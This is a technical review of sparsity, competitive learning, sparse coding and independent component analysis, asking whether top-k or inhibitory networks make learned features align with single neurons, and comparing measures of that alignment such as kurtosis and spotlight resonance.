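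Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture could produce a fully monosemantic language model. Korznikov and colleagues trained a language model on children's stories with at most 8 of 8,192 neurons active in each layer, and their results suggest that this conclusion was too pessimistic about sparsity. They had another language model describe individual neurons and then use each description to predict which texts activate that neuron. The describing model's accuracy averaged 0.866 for the sparse network and 0.667 for a network of the same width without top-k, where guessing gives 0.5. This large improvement still falls well short of proving that the neurons are fully monosemantic. A wide layer trained on simple stories is also a favourable case, because the cross-entropy argument is weakest when neurons are plentiful.

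### Features coded by combinations

If more than one neuron can be active, a feature doesn't need its own neuron. Suppose a layer has four neurons and k = 2. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six mutually exclusive features by setting both neurons of a pair to 1. Top-2 selection removes nothing, because only two neurons are ever nonzero. The next layer can detect a feature by adding the activations of its two neurons, subtracting 1.5 and applying a ReLU, which gives 0.5 for the right pair and zero for every other. Each neuron responds to three features, so the neurons are not monosemantic. The features are not neuron-aligned either, because each feature's direction is 45° from the nearest axis.

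Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses a code of this kind that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described in 1989. The code represents coloured shapes. Neurons A and B together stand for green, and D and E together stand for square. Olah considers it more natural to interpret such a code through combinations of neurons than through single ones.

A layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 34 million pairs and about 5 × 10²⁶ sets of eight, but these combinations become ambiguous when several features are present. In the four-neuron layer with k raised to 4, the pairs AB and CD together activate all four neurons, and so do AC and BD. Olah describes this as a trade-off. If features can occur in any combination, m on-off neurons can represent only m features, but if features never occur together, the number can grow exponentially with m.

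How much a top-k layer could gain from combinations therefore depends on how many features are present at once. If a of n features are present, the layer needs a different set of k active neurons for each of the possible selections, at least when neurons are only on or off. For N neurons, this requires

C(n, a) ≤ C(N, k),

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a things from n. With N = 8,192 and k = 8, this allows no more than 8,192 features if eight are present at a time, but about 10 million if four are. These are upper limits, and a code that the next layer can read with a weighted sum and a threshold would hold far fewer. Graded activations could also carry more information than on-off ones. Still, a value of k well above the number of features present leaves plenty of room for combination codes.

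Unlike top-k, L1 always penalizes a pair of neurons more than a single neuron, but the network might still use pairs if it has more features to represent than neurons.

The high score of the neurons in the 8-of-8,192 model is some evidence that the model doesn't use an arbitrary combination code. If the network had assigned 100,000 features to random pairs of neurons, each neuron would respond to about 24 unrelated features, which a short description would rarely capture. Combinations of related features are harder to rule out. A neuron that helps encode "loud noise", "loud bang" and "loud music" could get a good score as a neuron for loud sounds, even though the network distinguishes the three only by which other neurons are active.

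## Competitive learning and lateral inhibition

Networks whose neurons compete to respond are decades older than language models with top-k activations. In the early ones, each neuron changed its incoming weights by a fixed rule, without a task or training loss, and researchers then looked at what it had come to respond to. Most of these rules are Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. The competition usually came from lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress others in the same layer.

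### Orientation-selective neurons from random connections

Many neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond only to bars or edges near a particular orientation. *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex* (von der Malsburg, 1973) aimed to show that this selectivity could arise through learning, without genetically specified wiring. It simulated a sheet of 169 excitatory and 169 inhibitory neurons. Each excitatory neuron received random positive weights from all 19 cells of a model retina. The stimuli were nine bars at different orientations, each lighting seven retinal cells. An active excitatory neuron excited its immediate neighbours and, through the inhibitory neurons, suppressed others slightly further away. Each excitatory neuron's output was the amount by which its total input exceeded a threshold, much like a ReLU with a negative bias.

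After each stimulus, the weight from each lit retinal cell to a neuron rose by 0.05 times the neuron's output. The simulation then scaled all 19 of the neuron's weights so that their sum stayed at 2.375. If every weight is 0.125 and the neuron's output is 1, the seven weights from lit cells rise to 0.175, and scaling then brings them to 0.153 and the other twelve to 0.109. The neuron will respond more strongly to this bar next time, and less strongly to bars that share few retinal cells with it.

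| Response of the 169 excitatory neurons | Before learning | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| To no bar | 12 | 43 | 21 |
| To one continuous range of orientations | 87 | 118 | 147 |
| To separate ranges of orientations | 70 | 8 | 1 |

Just over half of the neurons were already selective before learning. Bars of similar orientation share retinal cells, so a neuron with random weights that responds to one bar often responds to the next. Any count of selective neurons should therefore be compared with the count in an untrained network. After 100 rounds of learning, only eight neurons responded to exactly one bar, while 132 responded to between two and four neighbouring bars.

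The lateral connections stayed fixed during learning. At the end, inhibition was suppressing the responses of 20 neurons to a second range of orientations, so it contributed directly to their selectivity. The excitatory connections also pushed some silent neurons over the threshold when their neighbours fired, and these neurons then began to learn. A top-k layer has no such mechanism for activating its dead neurons.

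### One winner

*Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning* (Rumelhart and Zipser, 1985), reprinted in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), reduced competitive learning to three essentials: the neurons start out identical except for random differences, each has a limited total strength, and they compete to respond to an input.

Rumelhart and Zipser recount that Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, had also needed to limit connection strength when he tried to make a perceptron sort patterns into two sets without a teacher. His first rule strengthened the weights from active inputs when the output was 1 and weakened them when it was 0. Eventually, every pattern ended up in the same set. Rosenblatt solved this by shrinking all the weights by a fixed fraction before each increase, so that strengthening some connections weakened the rest.

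In competitive learning, each neuron's weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the neuron with the largest weighted sum of the inputs wins. If n of the inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, the weight from input i to neuron j changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = g(xᵢ/n − wᵢⱼ) if neuron j wins, and 0 if it loses,

where g is the learning rate. Suppose neuron A has weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), neuron B has (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and the input is (1, 1, 0, 0). A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Its weights then move towards (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and with g = 0.1 they become (0.41, 0.32, 0.18, 0.09). B's weights stay the same. A would now score 0.73 on this input, so it is more likely to keep winning it.

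Once a neuron wins a stable set of inputs, its weights settle where the average of xᵢ/n − wᵢⱼ over that set is zero, so its weight vector is the mean of those inputs after each has been divided by its n. The weight vector is therefore a cluster centre, as in k-means, except that k-means assigns each input to the nearest centre instead of to the neuron with the largest weighted sum.

In one experiment, Rumelhart and Zipser showed two competing neurons a 4-by-4 grid on which two adjacent points were lit at a time. Each neuron came to respond to one half of the grid. The network's only information about which points were neighbours was that they lit up together. Of the 24 possible pairs, a straight split leaves ten wholly inside each half and only four across the boundary, so it groups stimuli that overlap. Vertical and horizontal splits work equally well, so the random starting weights determine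 which one the network learns.

Clusters based on overlap need not match the categories an observer has in mind. On a square grid, the average of all the horizontal lines is the same uniform grey as the average of all the vertical lines, so two competing neurons cannot separate the two orientations by their cluster centres. Rumelhart and Zipser found that presenting extra, correlated stimuli alongside the original ones could act as a kind of teacher and produce detectors that would not have developed otherwise.

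### Several winners and the bars task

Clustering assigns each input to a single cluster, but an image usually contains several things at once. Mozer's *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* addresses this by repeating the competition. After one neuron in a group wins, the algorithm subtracts the winner's weight vector from the input, and another group competes for what is left.

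Another solution is to let several neurons in the same layer be active and train the inhibition between them. Földiák (1990), in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*, tested this on what became known as the bars task. Each image is an 8-by-8 grid of pixels in which each of 16 possible bars (eight rows and eight columns) appears independently with probability 1/8. The network has 64 inputs and 16 neurons, whose outputs are 0 or 1.

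An image contains two bars on average, and 61% of images contain at least two. A layer with one winner can represent only one bar at a time. To give each combination its own winner, it would need 120 neurons for the pairs alone.

Földiák's network has three learning rules. If xⱼ is pixel j and yᵢ is the output of neuron i, they are

- feedforward weights: Δqᵢⱼ = β yᵢ(xⱼ − qᵢⱼ)
- lateral weights: Δwᵢⱼ = −α(yᵢyⱼ − p²), with wᵢⱼ never above zero
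- thresholds: Δtᵢ = γ(yᵢ − p)

where α, β and γ are learning rates and p is the fraction of images on which each neuron should be active, here 1/8.

The first rule is the competitive rule applied to every active neuron instead of a single winner. The second is anti-Hebbian, because neurons that are active together come to inhibit each other more. If two neurons respond to the same bar, they are active together on 1/8 of the images. Independent neurons would be active together on only 1/64, so the inhibition between the two grows until one stops responding to that bar. The third rule acts against neurons that respond to several bars. A neuron that responds to either of two bars is active on 15/64 of the images, almost twice the target, so its threshold rises. A silent neuron's threshold falls until it starts to respond, which prevents dead neurons.

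After training, each of the 16 neurons responded to one bar. An active neuron's weights move towards the whole image, but only its own bar is present every time it is active, while the other bars vary from one image to the next. The weights of a neuron that detects one row therefore approach 1 for the eight pixels in the row and 15/64, or about 0.23, for every other pixel.

Akira Date's (2005) lecture notes, *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* ("Self-organising neural network models"), place sparse codes like this one between local codes, where one neuron is active, and fully distributed codes, where half of them are. Földiák's rules control how often each neuron is active, while top-k controls how many neurons are active on each input. In the bars task, images contain two bars on average, but only 29% contain exactly two, so top-2 selection would allow the wrong number of active neurons on most images.

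Decorrelation alone doesn't explain why the bars end up on single neurons. If a layer's activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances, they stay that way after any rotation, so a linear layer could meet this requirement with every neuron mixing all 16 bars. Földiák's neurons can't form such a mixture because their outputs must be 0 or 1 and each has its own target rate. The inhibition makes neurons respond to different things, and the thresholds and on-off outputs favor the neuron axes over other directions.

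The task is also unusually favourable, because the network has exactly as many neurons as there are bars and p equals the true frequency of each bar. The designer of a language model doesn't know the corresponding numbers. But the method also works beyond this setup. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace a long series of later networks back to Földiák's. These networks also learn lateral inhibition to decorrelate their neurons, and they used continuous activations at first and simulated spikes later. Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009), in *A robust biologically plausible implementation of ICA-like learning*, solved the bars task with adaptive inhibition and neurons that regulate their own activity. Their network also learned localised edge detectors from natural images, a result better known from sparse coding.

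### The computational power of winner-take-all

*On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All* (Maass, 2000) proved that winner-take-all keeps enough information to be useful for general computation. The proof compares it with threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

A feedforward circuit of threshold gates needs at least n(n − 1)/2 + n gates to compute which of n inputs is largest, for n ≥ 3. With 1,000 inputs, that is 500,500 gates. The obvious design uses exactly this many, with one gate to compare each pair of inputs and one for each output, so it is the smallest possible.

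Maass also showed that a single top-k gate can replace a network with one hidden layer of threshold gates and one output. The gate receives positively weighted sums of the inputs and gives the correct result for all inputs except a set of measure zero. A third theorem covers a gate whose output varies continuously with how many competitors an input beats. One such gate, also applied to positively weighted sums, can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as desired. In principle, then, a network loses no computational power if it uses inhibition only for competition.

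The construction behind the second theorem gives a simple network for exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. No single threshold gate can compute this, but three competing neurons can, with the second neuron as the output:

| Inputs | First neuron: 0.5 | Second neuron: a + b | Third neuron: 2(a + b) − 1.5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | First |
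| One is 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Second |
| Both 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Third |

Each neuron wins on a well-defined set of inputs, but none represents a or b. The second and third neurons weight a and b equally, and the winner shows only how many of the two are 1. Maass's theorems are about which functions a competitive layer can compute, and they don't imply that its neurons align with the features an observer would choose.

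### Evidence for networks trained by gradient descent

The early networks show that competition can turn random weights into selective neurons, and that the details of the competition determine whether those neurons represent clusters or parts. They are much weaker evidence that competition causes a network to align its features with neuron axes rather than rotated ones. Each rule adjusts a neuron according to that neuron's own output, and the networks had no later layer trained on a task that could have read a rotated code and sent back a learning signal. The output of competitive learning also lies on a neuron axis even before training, as it does in any k = 1 layer.

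In one case, competitive learning is a form of gradient descent. Suppose an autoencoder selects one winner, sets its activation to 1, and outputs the winner's weight vector wⱼ as its reconstruction of x/n. The loss is half the squared length of x/n − wⱼ. While the winner stays the same, a gradient step with learning rate g changes wⱼ by g(x/n − wⱼ) and leaves the other units' weights unchanged, as in Rumelhart and Zipser's rule. This is consistent with the k-means-like grouping that Makhzani and Frey saw early in training.

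In a network trained on some other task, losing neurons still get no gradient, so winners can still specialise, but the winner need not move towards the input. Suppose its incoming weights are (0.5, 0.5), its outgoing weight is 2 and the input is (1, 1). Its activation is then 1 and the output is 2. Rumelhart and Zipser's rule would leave the incoming weights unchanged, because they already equal x/n. But if the correct output is 1, gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.05, lowers them to (0.4, 0.4). The winner now responds less to the input it won, because its update depends on the error and on its outgoing weight.

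Gradient descent can therefore assign inputs to neurons according to what lowers the task loss, whether or not those inputs resemble each other. When k is greater than one, it can also converge to the combination codes described earlier. Unlike top-k selection, Földiák's inhibition would discourage these codes, because neurons that are often active together come to inhibit each other.

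## Sparse coding and independent component analysis

Földiák's network learned sparse codes from three separate rules, while sparse coding gets them from a single objective. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used this approach to test whether sparseness alone could explain why many neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges. Their model describes a small patch of a photograph, x, as a weighted sum of patterns φ₁, φ₂, … . The patterns form a dictionary, and the weight aᵢ on pattern φᵢ is the activation of neuron i. The cost of a patch is

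E = ½‖x − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and S penalizes each activation. With S(a) = |a|, the second term is an L1 penalty. Olshausen and Field also used log(1 + a²) for S.

Training alternates between two steps. The inference step keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the activations that minimise E for each patch. The learning step then keeps those activations fixed and changes each pattern by

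Δφᵢ = η aᵢ(x − Σⱼ aⱼφⱼ),

averaged over many patches, where η is the learning rate. The algorithm also has to control the lengths of the patterns to close the rescaling loophole.

When only one neuron is active, sparse coding learns much like competitive learning. When several are active, each neuron's pattern changes according to the part of the input they have together failed to reconstruct. In the bars task, Földiák's neuron for one row kept some weight on every pixel outside the row. In sparse coding, other neurons reconstruct the other bars, so those bars add little weight to the row neuron's pattern.

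As in a linear hidden layer, rotating the activations and the dictionary together leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the choice of axes depends on S alone.

On natural images, the algorithm learned patterns that were localised, oriented and bandpass. Each covered a small part of the patch, had a preferred orientation and captured details within a limited range of sizes. Simple cells, a common type of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), share these three properties. According to Olshausen and Field, no earlier unsupervised method had produced a full set of such patterns.

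The dictionary can also have more patterns than the patch has dimensions, which makes it overcomplete. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, point out that activations are then no longer linear functions of the image. Take the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The image (0.6, 0.8) could have the code (0.6, 0.8, 0), with an L1 norm of 1.4, or (0, 0, 1), with a norm of 1. The penalty favours the second, so the first neuron responds to the image (1, 0) but not to (0.6, 0.8), although its pattern overlaps with both.

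### Lateral inhibition as a way to minimise L1

In *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits* (2008), Rozell, Olshausen and colleagues showed how a network with lateral inhibition can carry out the inference step. Their method, the locally competitive algorithm, uses many neuron-like elements that operate in parallel and compete through thresholds.

Each neuron has an internal state uᵢ and an output aᵢ. For the L1 version, the output is the state moved towards zero by λ, or exactly zero if the state lies between −λ and λ. If all patterns have length 1, the state changes at the rate

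duᵢ/dt = φᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢ·φⱼ)aⱼ.

The first term is the overlap between the neuron's pattern and the image, and the second makes the state decay. The third is inhibition from the other neurons, which grows with their outputs and with how much their patterns overlap with this neuron's.

When the states stop changing, uᵢ − aᵢ equals φᵢ·(x − Σⱼ aⱼφⱼ), the overlap between pattern i and the remaining reconstruction error. For a neuron with positive output, this overlap is λ, so raising its output slightly would lower the reconstruction term and raise the penalty at the same rate, λ. For a silent neuron, the overlap is at most λ in either direction, so switching it on would not lower E. These are the conditions for minimising E with an L1 penalty, and because that problem is convex, the resting state is a global minimum of E.

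In the three-pattern example with λ = 0.1, the image (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the patterns by 0.6, 0.8 and 1. All three neurons would be active without inhibition, but the third settles at 0.9 and lowers the states of the other two to 0.06 and 0.08, below the threshold. Those two are then silent, so they don't inhibit the third.

If the patterns are orthogonal, φᵢ·φⱼ is zero for i ≠ j, so the neurons don't inhibit each other. The axes are still privileged in this algorithm because each neuron applies its own threshold independently. Lateral inhibition corrects for overlap between patterns. Top-k selection has no such correction, since it compares activations without regard to which patterns overlap.

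### When the data determine the axes

So far, a sparse basis is just the one that minimizes some penalty. Independent component analysis (ICA) gives conditions under which one set of axes is also the correct one. It assumes that the data are mixtures x = As of statistically independent sources s, where both A and s are unknown. In the standard example, two microphones record different mixtures of two pieces of music. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined ICA as a search for the linear transformation that makes the outputs as independent as possible.

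A common first step is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the variables uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. If the sources also have variance 1, the covariance of x is AAᵀ. After whitening, the covariance is the identity matrix, so the new mixing matrix is a rotation (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*). Correlations cannot determine which rotation it is, because white data stay white after any rotation.

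Comon's identifiability theorem shows that if at most one source is Gaussian, the rotated components are independent only when they match the original sources up to order and sign. The sources' scale would also be unknown without the convention that they have variance 1. The remaining ambiguities are the signed permutations, which are exactly the rotations that preserve the L1 norm of every vector.

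The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. This theorem states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. For two sources, rotated components have the form

y₁ = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t and y₂ = −s₁ sin t + s₂ cos t.

Unless t is a multiple of 90°, both sources appear in both sums. If y₁ and y₂ were independent, both sources would have to be Gaussian, which the assumption excludes. With two Gaussian sources of equal variance, every rotation gives independent components, so no amount of data can reveal the original axes.

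The L1 penalty on a linear hidden layer is closely related to independent component analysis. Forré writes the average log-likelihood of an unmixing matrix W as log|det W| plus the sum of the expected log densities of the recovered sources under an assumed distribution. For a rotation, log|det W| is zero. If we assume Laplace sources with variance 1, the log density of each recovered source z is −√2|z| plus a constant, so the most likely rotation is the one that gives the recovered sources the lowest expected L1 norm.

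However, an algorithm can choose the wrong axes if it assumes the wrong source distribution. For example, two independent sources distributed uniformly over the same interval fill a square. Their axes are identifiable by Comon's theorem, but the average L1 norm is lower when the diagonals are used as axes, as it was for uniform features earlier, so an algorithm that assumes Laplace sources would choose the diagonals. Forré analyses how far the assumed distribution can depart from the true one before the correct solution stops attracting a gradient algorithm.

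Weaker assumptions about the sources also weaken the theorem. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces full independence with a condition on the sources' conditional means and finds that non-Gaussianity is no longer enough for identifiability. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) studies which mixing matrices are identifiable when there are more sources than dimensions and one source may be Gaussian. Some are not identifiable. For example, suppose two non-Gaussian sources lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a Gaussian one lies along (1, 1). If the first two each contain some independent Gaussian noise, the third could equally lie along (2, 0.5), with the noise redistributed to give the same data. Features in superposition are an overcomplete case, and a linear readout couldn't recover all of them even if the mixing matrix were known.

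In *The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) trained an ICA network on natural scenes and obtained localised, oriented filters, some of them much like those of Olshausen and Field. In the conference version, Bell and Sejnowski (1996) compared these filters with two other sets of decorrelating filters and found that the ICA filters' outputs were more sparsely distributed. They suggested that simple cells might form an information-theoretic coordinate system for images.

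### How much the oriented axes gain

A preferred basis can look distinctive and still be only slightly better than the alternatives. Bethge (2006) found that ICA removed less than 5% more redundancy from grey-scale images than any other decorrelating basis. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) extended the comparison to colour in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, choosing the dataset on which an earlier study had reported the largest advantage for ICA.

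Their measure was multi-information, the sum of the entropies of the individual outputs minus their joint entropy. It is zero only if the outputs are independent. A rotation doesn't change the joint entropy, so comparing two rotations requires estimating only the individual entropies, which is much easier.

Eichhorn and colleagues took about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels and whitened them. Every linear transformation that removes correlations is whitening followed by some rotation, apart from a final rescaling that doesn't affect multi-information, so they could use whitening with a random rotation as the baseline. This baseline already reduced multi-information relative to the raw pixels by 4.07 bits per output for colour patches and 3.13 for grey ones. The next table gives the further reduction from choosing a particular rotation, in bits per output and as a share of that basis's total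 reduction.

| Basis | Colour, further bits | Colour, share | Grey, further bits | Grey, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening, which stays closest to the pixels | 0.059 | 1.4% | 0.026 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 0.063 | 1.5% | 0.035 | 1.1% |
| ICA | 0.135 | 3.2% | 0.077 | 2.4% |

ICA had the lowest multi-information in both cases, as expected, but most of the reduction came from whitening. Larger patches hardly changed the result. In a separate test of image coding with limited precision, ordinary principal components gave a better trade-off between storage and reconstruction error than ICA did.

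Eichhorn and colleagues then fitted a model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on the length of its vector. Rotations don't affect this model, so it has no preferred axis. It has two parameters, whereas the ICA model for colour patches has over 10,000, but it described new patches better, with an average log-loss of 1.67 bits per component for colour and 1.65 for grey, against 1.78 and 1.85 for ICA.

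The assumption of independent sources therefore fails for natural images, as a shuffling test confirmed. Shuffling each ICA output separately across patches made the outputs independent without changing their individual distributions. After rotation to random axes, the shuffled outputs were almost Gaussian, as the central limit theorem predicts, but the real outputs had a sharply peaked, roughly Laplace distribution.

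One likely cause is that contrast varies between image patches. If a patch of plain wall gives small values on every axis and a patch of foliage gives large ones, the values on any axis will usually be near zero and occasionally far from it. A neuron can therefore have a peaked, heavy-tailed activation distribution even when its axis is no better than a random one.

The fitted distributions also give a rough estimate of how strongly an L1 penalty would discourage rotating the basis. A random rotation would raise the expected L1 norm by about 9% for colour patches and 5% for grey ones, compared with the 4.5-fold increase from thoroughly mixing independent features that are active 5% of the time. The features inside a language model may be closer to either case, and we can't tell which from the theory of L1.

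Other researchers had reported much larger gains for ICA. Lewicki and Olshausen found an improvement of 15–20%. Eichhorn and colleagues object that this study first filtered the images, which removed many of the ordinary correlations and made the rest look more important. Lee and colleagues reported gains of about 20% for grey images and more than 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce these gains on the same data and could not identify the reason, because the earlier papers did not specify the estimation procedure. Eichhorn and colleagues published their code and data, and their estimators had given correct results on artificial data, so their smaller figure seems more reliable.

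A gain of less than 5% might still matter for vision, since textures can differ mainly in statistics that correlations do not capture. Eichhorn and colleagues considered this and sampled artificial patches from both models, but the ICA patches looked no more natural than those from the randomly rotated model. However, their result applies to linear codes with as many outputs as inputs, and not directly to Olshausen and Field's overcomplete model. The total amount of dependence in natural images also remains disputed. Petrov and Zhaoping estimated that dependencies beyond correlation were about a fifth as large as the correlations, while Chandler and Field's results suggested that they were larger.

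### From sparse coding to autoencoders

Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every input, which is slow for large datasets. The k-sparse autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey replaces this with one matrix multiplication and top-k selection. They kept the hidden layer otherwise linear to study sparsity by itself. On handwritten digits and images of toy objects, the learned features gave better classification than those of denoising autoencoders, networks trained with dropout and restricted Boltzmann machines, which were popular alternatives at the time. Gao and colleagues later based the top-k sparse autoencoders they fitted to language models on this design.

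The faster encoder can select the wrong neurons when patterns overlap. In the three-pattern example, the image (0.6, 0.8) has overlaps of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with the patterns. Top-2 selection keeps the second and third neurons, and using their overlaps as activations reconstructs the image as (0.6, 1.6). The locally competitive algorithm used only the third neuron, because inhibition removed the second neuron's redundant response.

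Top-k selection is reliable when the overlaps between patterns are small. Suppose k patterns of length 1 are present at strength 1, and any two patterns in the dictionary have an inner product of at most μ in absolute value. A pattern that is present scores at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, and an absent one scores at most kμ. Top-k therefore always finds the right patterns if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. For k = 10, this requires μ below about 0.053, which is strict for a very overcomplete dictionary. But this is a worst-case bound, and positive and negative overlaps often cancel.

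Makhzani and Frey's next design, in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014), compares each neuron's activations across a batch of training inputs, instead of comparing different neurons on the same input. It keeps only the largest few per cent of each neuron's activations. With a batch of 100 inputs and a limit of 5%, each neuron keeps five. This method, called lifetime sparsity, prevents most dead neurons, as Földiák's adjustable thresholds do, because each neuron keeps some activations in every batch.

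Lifetime sparsity doesn't limit how many neurons are active on a given input, so a complex image can use more of them than a simple one. It also allows more rescaling than top-k, because multiplying one neuron's activations by a positive factor doesn't change their ranking across the batch. Neurons with large weights therefore can't displace others. The axes are still privileged, since rotating the layer would mix activations that the algorithm ranks separately. But the quota of activations each neuron keeps can be wrong for its feature. If a neuron represents something present in 1% of inputs but may keep 5% of its activations, it can also keep its responses to four times as many unrelated inputs.

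### Why alignment is partly built in

In sparse coding and these autoencoders, the neurons' activations are the coefficients of the dictionary. Pattern φᵢ is what neuron i adds to the reconstruction, so every learned pattern belongs to one neuron by definition. This is also true of bad dictionaries, such as the randomly rotated basis of Eichhorn and colleagues, in which each output had its own pattern but the patterns had no regular structure.

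Evidence of alignment therefore has to come from comparing the neurons' patterns with features identified in some other way, such as the bars in Földiák's images or the known sources in a simulated recording. It isn't enough that each neuron has a pattern. Natural images have no agreed list of features, so researchers have compared the learned patterns with simple cells instead, and the match is imperfect. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* notes that Ringach found important differences between ICA filters and the simple cells of macaques.

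Even an ideal sparse dictionary may not align with the features an observer expects. Suppose one neuron represents a horizontal edge, another represents a vertical edge, and the two patterns are orthogonal and of length 1. An image of a corner activates both neurons at strength 1, so the corner's direction lies 45° from each axis. With a spare neuron, the dictionary could give the corner its own pattern of length 1, which would lower the L1 norm for that image from 2 to 1.41. Whether training does this depends on how often corners occur and what else the spare neuron could represent.

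## How to measure alignment between features and neurons

The true features in the bars task are known, so Földiák could check that each neuron responded to one bar. Researchers have no such list of features for networks trained on photographs or text, so they use less direct measures. Each measure mainly tests whether the layer has a privileged basis, whether its features are neuron-aligned, or whether its neurons are monosemantic.

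| Measure | What it compares | Main claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | Extreme values on neuron axes and on rotated axes | Privileged basis |
| Spotlight resonance | Density of activation vectors near the axes and between them | Privileged basis |
| Neuron matching | Neurons of two separately trained networks | Privileged basis |
| Inspection of top inputs | Inputs that most activate a neuron or a random direction | Neuron-aligned features |
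| One-neuron probe | The best single neuron and the whole layer, for a labelled feature | Neuron-aligned features |
| Circuit size | The number of neurons that a task needs | Neuron-aligned features |
| Monosemanticity index | A neuron's strongest response and its total response to known features | Monosemantic neurons |
| Explanation score | A neuron's activations and predictions from a short description | Monosemantic neurons |

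### Kurtosis

The kurtosis of a set of values is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for values that are mostly near zero with a few extremes. Suppose a feature is active 5% of the time, follows a zero-mean Gaussian when active, and has an overall variance of 1. Its variance when active is then 20, so its average fourth power is 0.05 × 3 × 20² = 60. This is also its kurtosis, because the overall variance is 1.

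If a neuron mixes independent features of this kind with coefficients q₁, q₂, …, whose squares sum to 1, its kurtosis is

3 + 57(q₁⁴ + q₂⁴ + …).

In an equal mixture of 100 features, each coefficient is 0.1 and the kurtosis is only 3.57. A random rotation of a wide layer produces similar mixtures, so a large drop in kurtosis after rotation is evidence that the neuron axes are special.

High kurtosis is not evidence that the neurons are monosemantic. A feature active 1% of the time has a kurtosis of 300, so a neuron that mixes five such features equally has a kurtosis of 3 + 297/5, or about 62. A neuron with a single feature active 5% of the time has a slightly lower kurtosis, 60.

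Comparing kurtosis with the reference value of 3 can also be misleading. Suppose every neuron is a thorough mixture, but half of the inputs produce activation vectors three times as long as the other half. Each neuron then has a kurtosis of 4.9 over all inputs, which wrongly suggests alignment. Every rotated axis also has a kurtosis of 4.9, so the rotated control avoids this error.

Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in the residual stream by computing the kurtosis over the coordinates of each token's activation vector and then averaging over tokens. However, a neuron that carries no information about the input can make this measure high. Suppose that in a layer of 1,000 neurons, one neuron has the value 20 on every input and the others contain standard Gaussian noise. The kurtosis within each vector is about 83, and rotation lowers it to about 3. A value of 3 on the original axes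 is also inconclusive, as Elhage and colleagues note, because features with Gaussian activations would produce it even in a privileged basis.

### Top inputs and random directions

An older approach is to test whether the inputs that activate a neuron are easier to interpret than those that activate a random direction. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single neurons with the images that projected furthest along random directions, and found both sets similarly easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues (2017) instead counted how many units matched labelled visual concepts, and found fewer matches after rotating the basis. Godfrey and colleagues later used the same approach to count concept units.

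The two results can both be right, because top inputs are a poor test of alignment. Suppose each input contains exactly one of 1,000 equally common features, and each feature has its own neuron. A random direction gives every neuron a different weight, so the 0.1% of inputs that project furthest along it all contain the feature with the largest weight. An observer looking only at those inputs would see a single concept, as they would for a neuron. But the random direction responds positively to about 500 features, while the neuron responds to only one.

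*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that MLP neurons in language models are polysemantic over a broad range of activations, although their top activations can be as monosemantic as those of a fitted dictionary. Comparisons between neurons and random directions should therefore use inputs sampled from the whole range of activations.

Counting matches with labelled concepts does not rely on top inputs, but the count depends on which concepts are listed and how close a match has to be. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, also objects that Bau's approach considers only positive activations.

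### Spotlight resonance

Bird's own method needs no list of concepts. It rotates a direction, called the spotlight, through a full circle in the plane of two privileged axes. At each angle, it records the share of activation vectors whose cosine with the spotlight is at least some threshold, such as 0.9, which means they lie within about 26° of it. It repeats this for all pairs of axes. If the vectors cluster around the axes, the share rises each time the spotlight passes an axis.

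To find out what causes clustering, Bird trained small autoencoders whose activation function had its own preferred directions, mostly different from the neuron axes. One example, trained on handwritten digits, had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. Training used ordinary gradient descent with momentum, with no normalisation or penalty, so that the activation function would be the only source of preferred axes. After training, the vectors clustered around the function's directions and did not align with the neuron axes.

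Every condition in that experiment had preferred directions. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) added a condition without them by comparing ordinary tanh, applied to each neuron separately, with a version that squashes only the length of the whole vector. The two functions are identical along the neuron axes and differ elsewhere. Activations tended to form discrete clusters with ordinary tanh and to remain continuous with the other version. Together, the experiments give good causal evidence that a per-neuron function shapes the layer before it, at least in small autoencoders.

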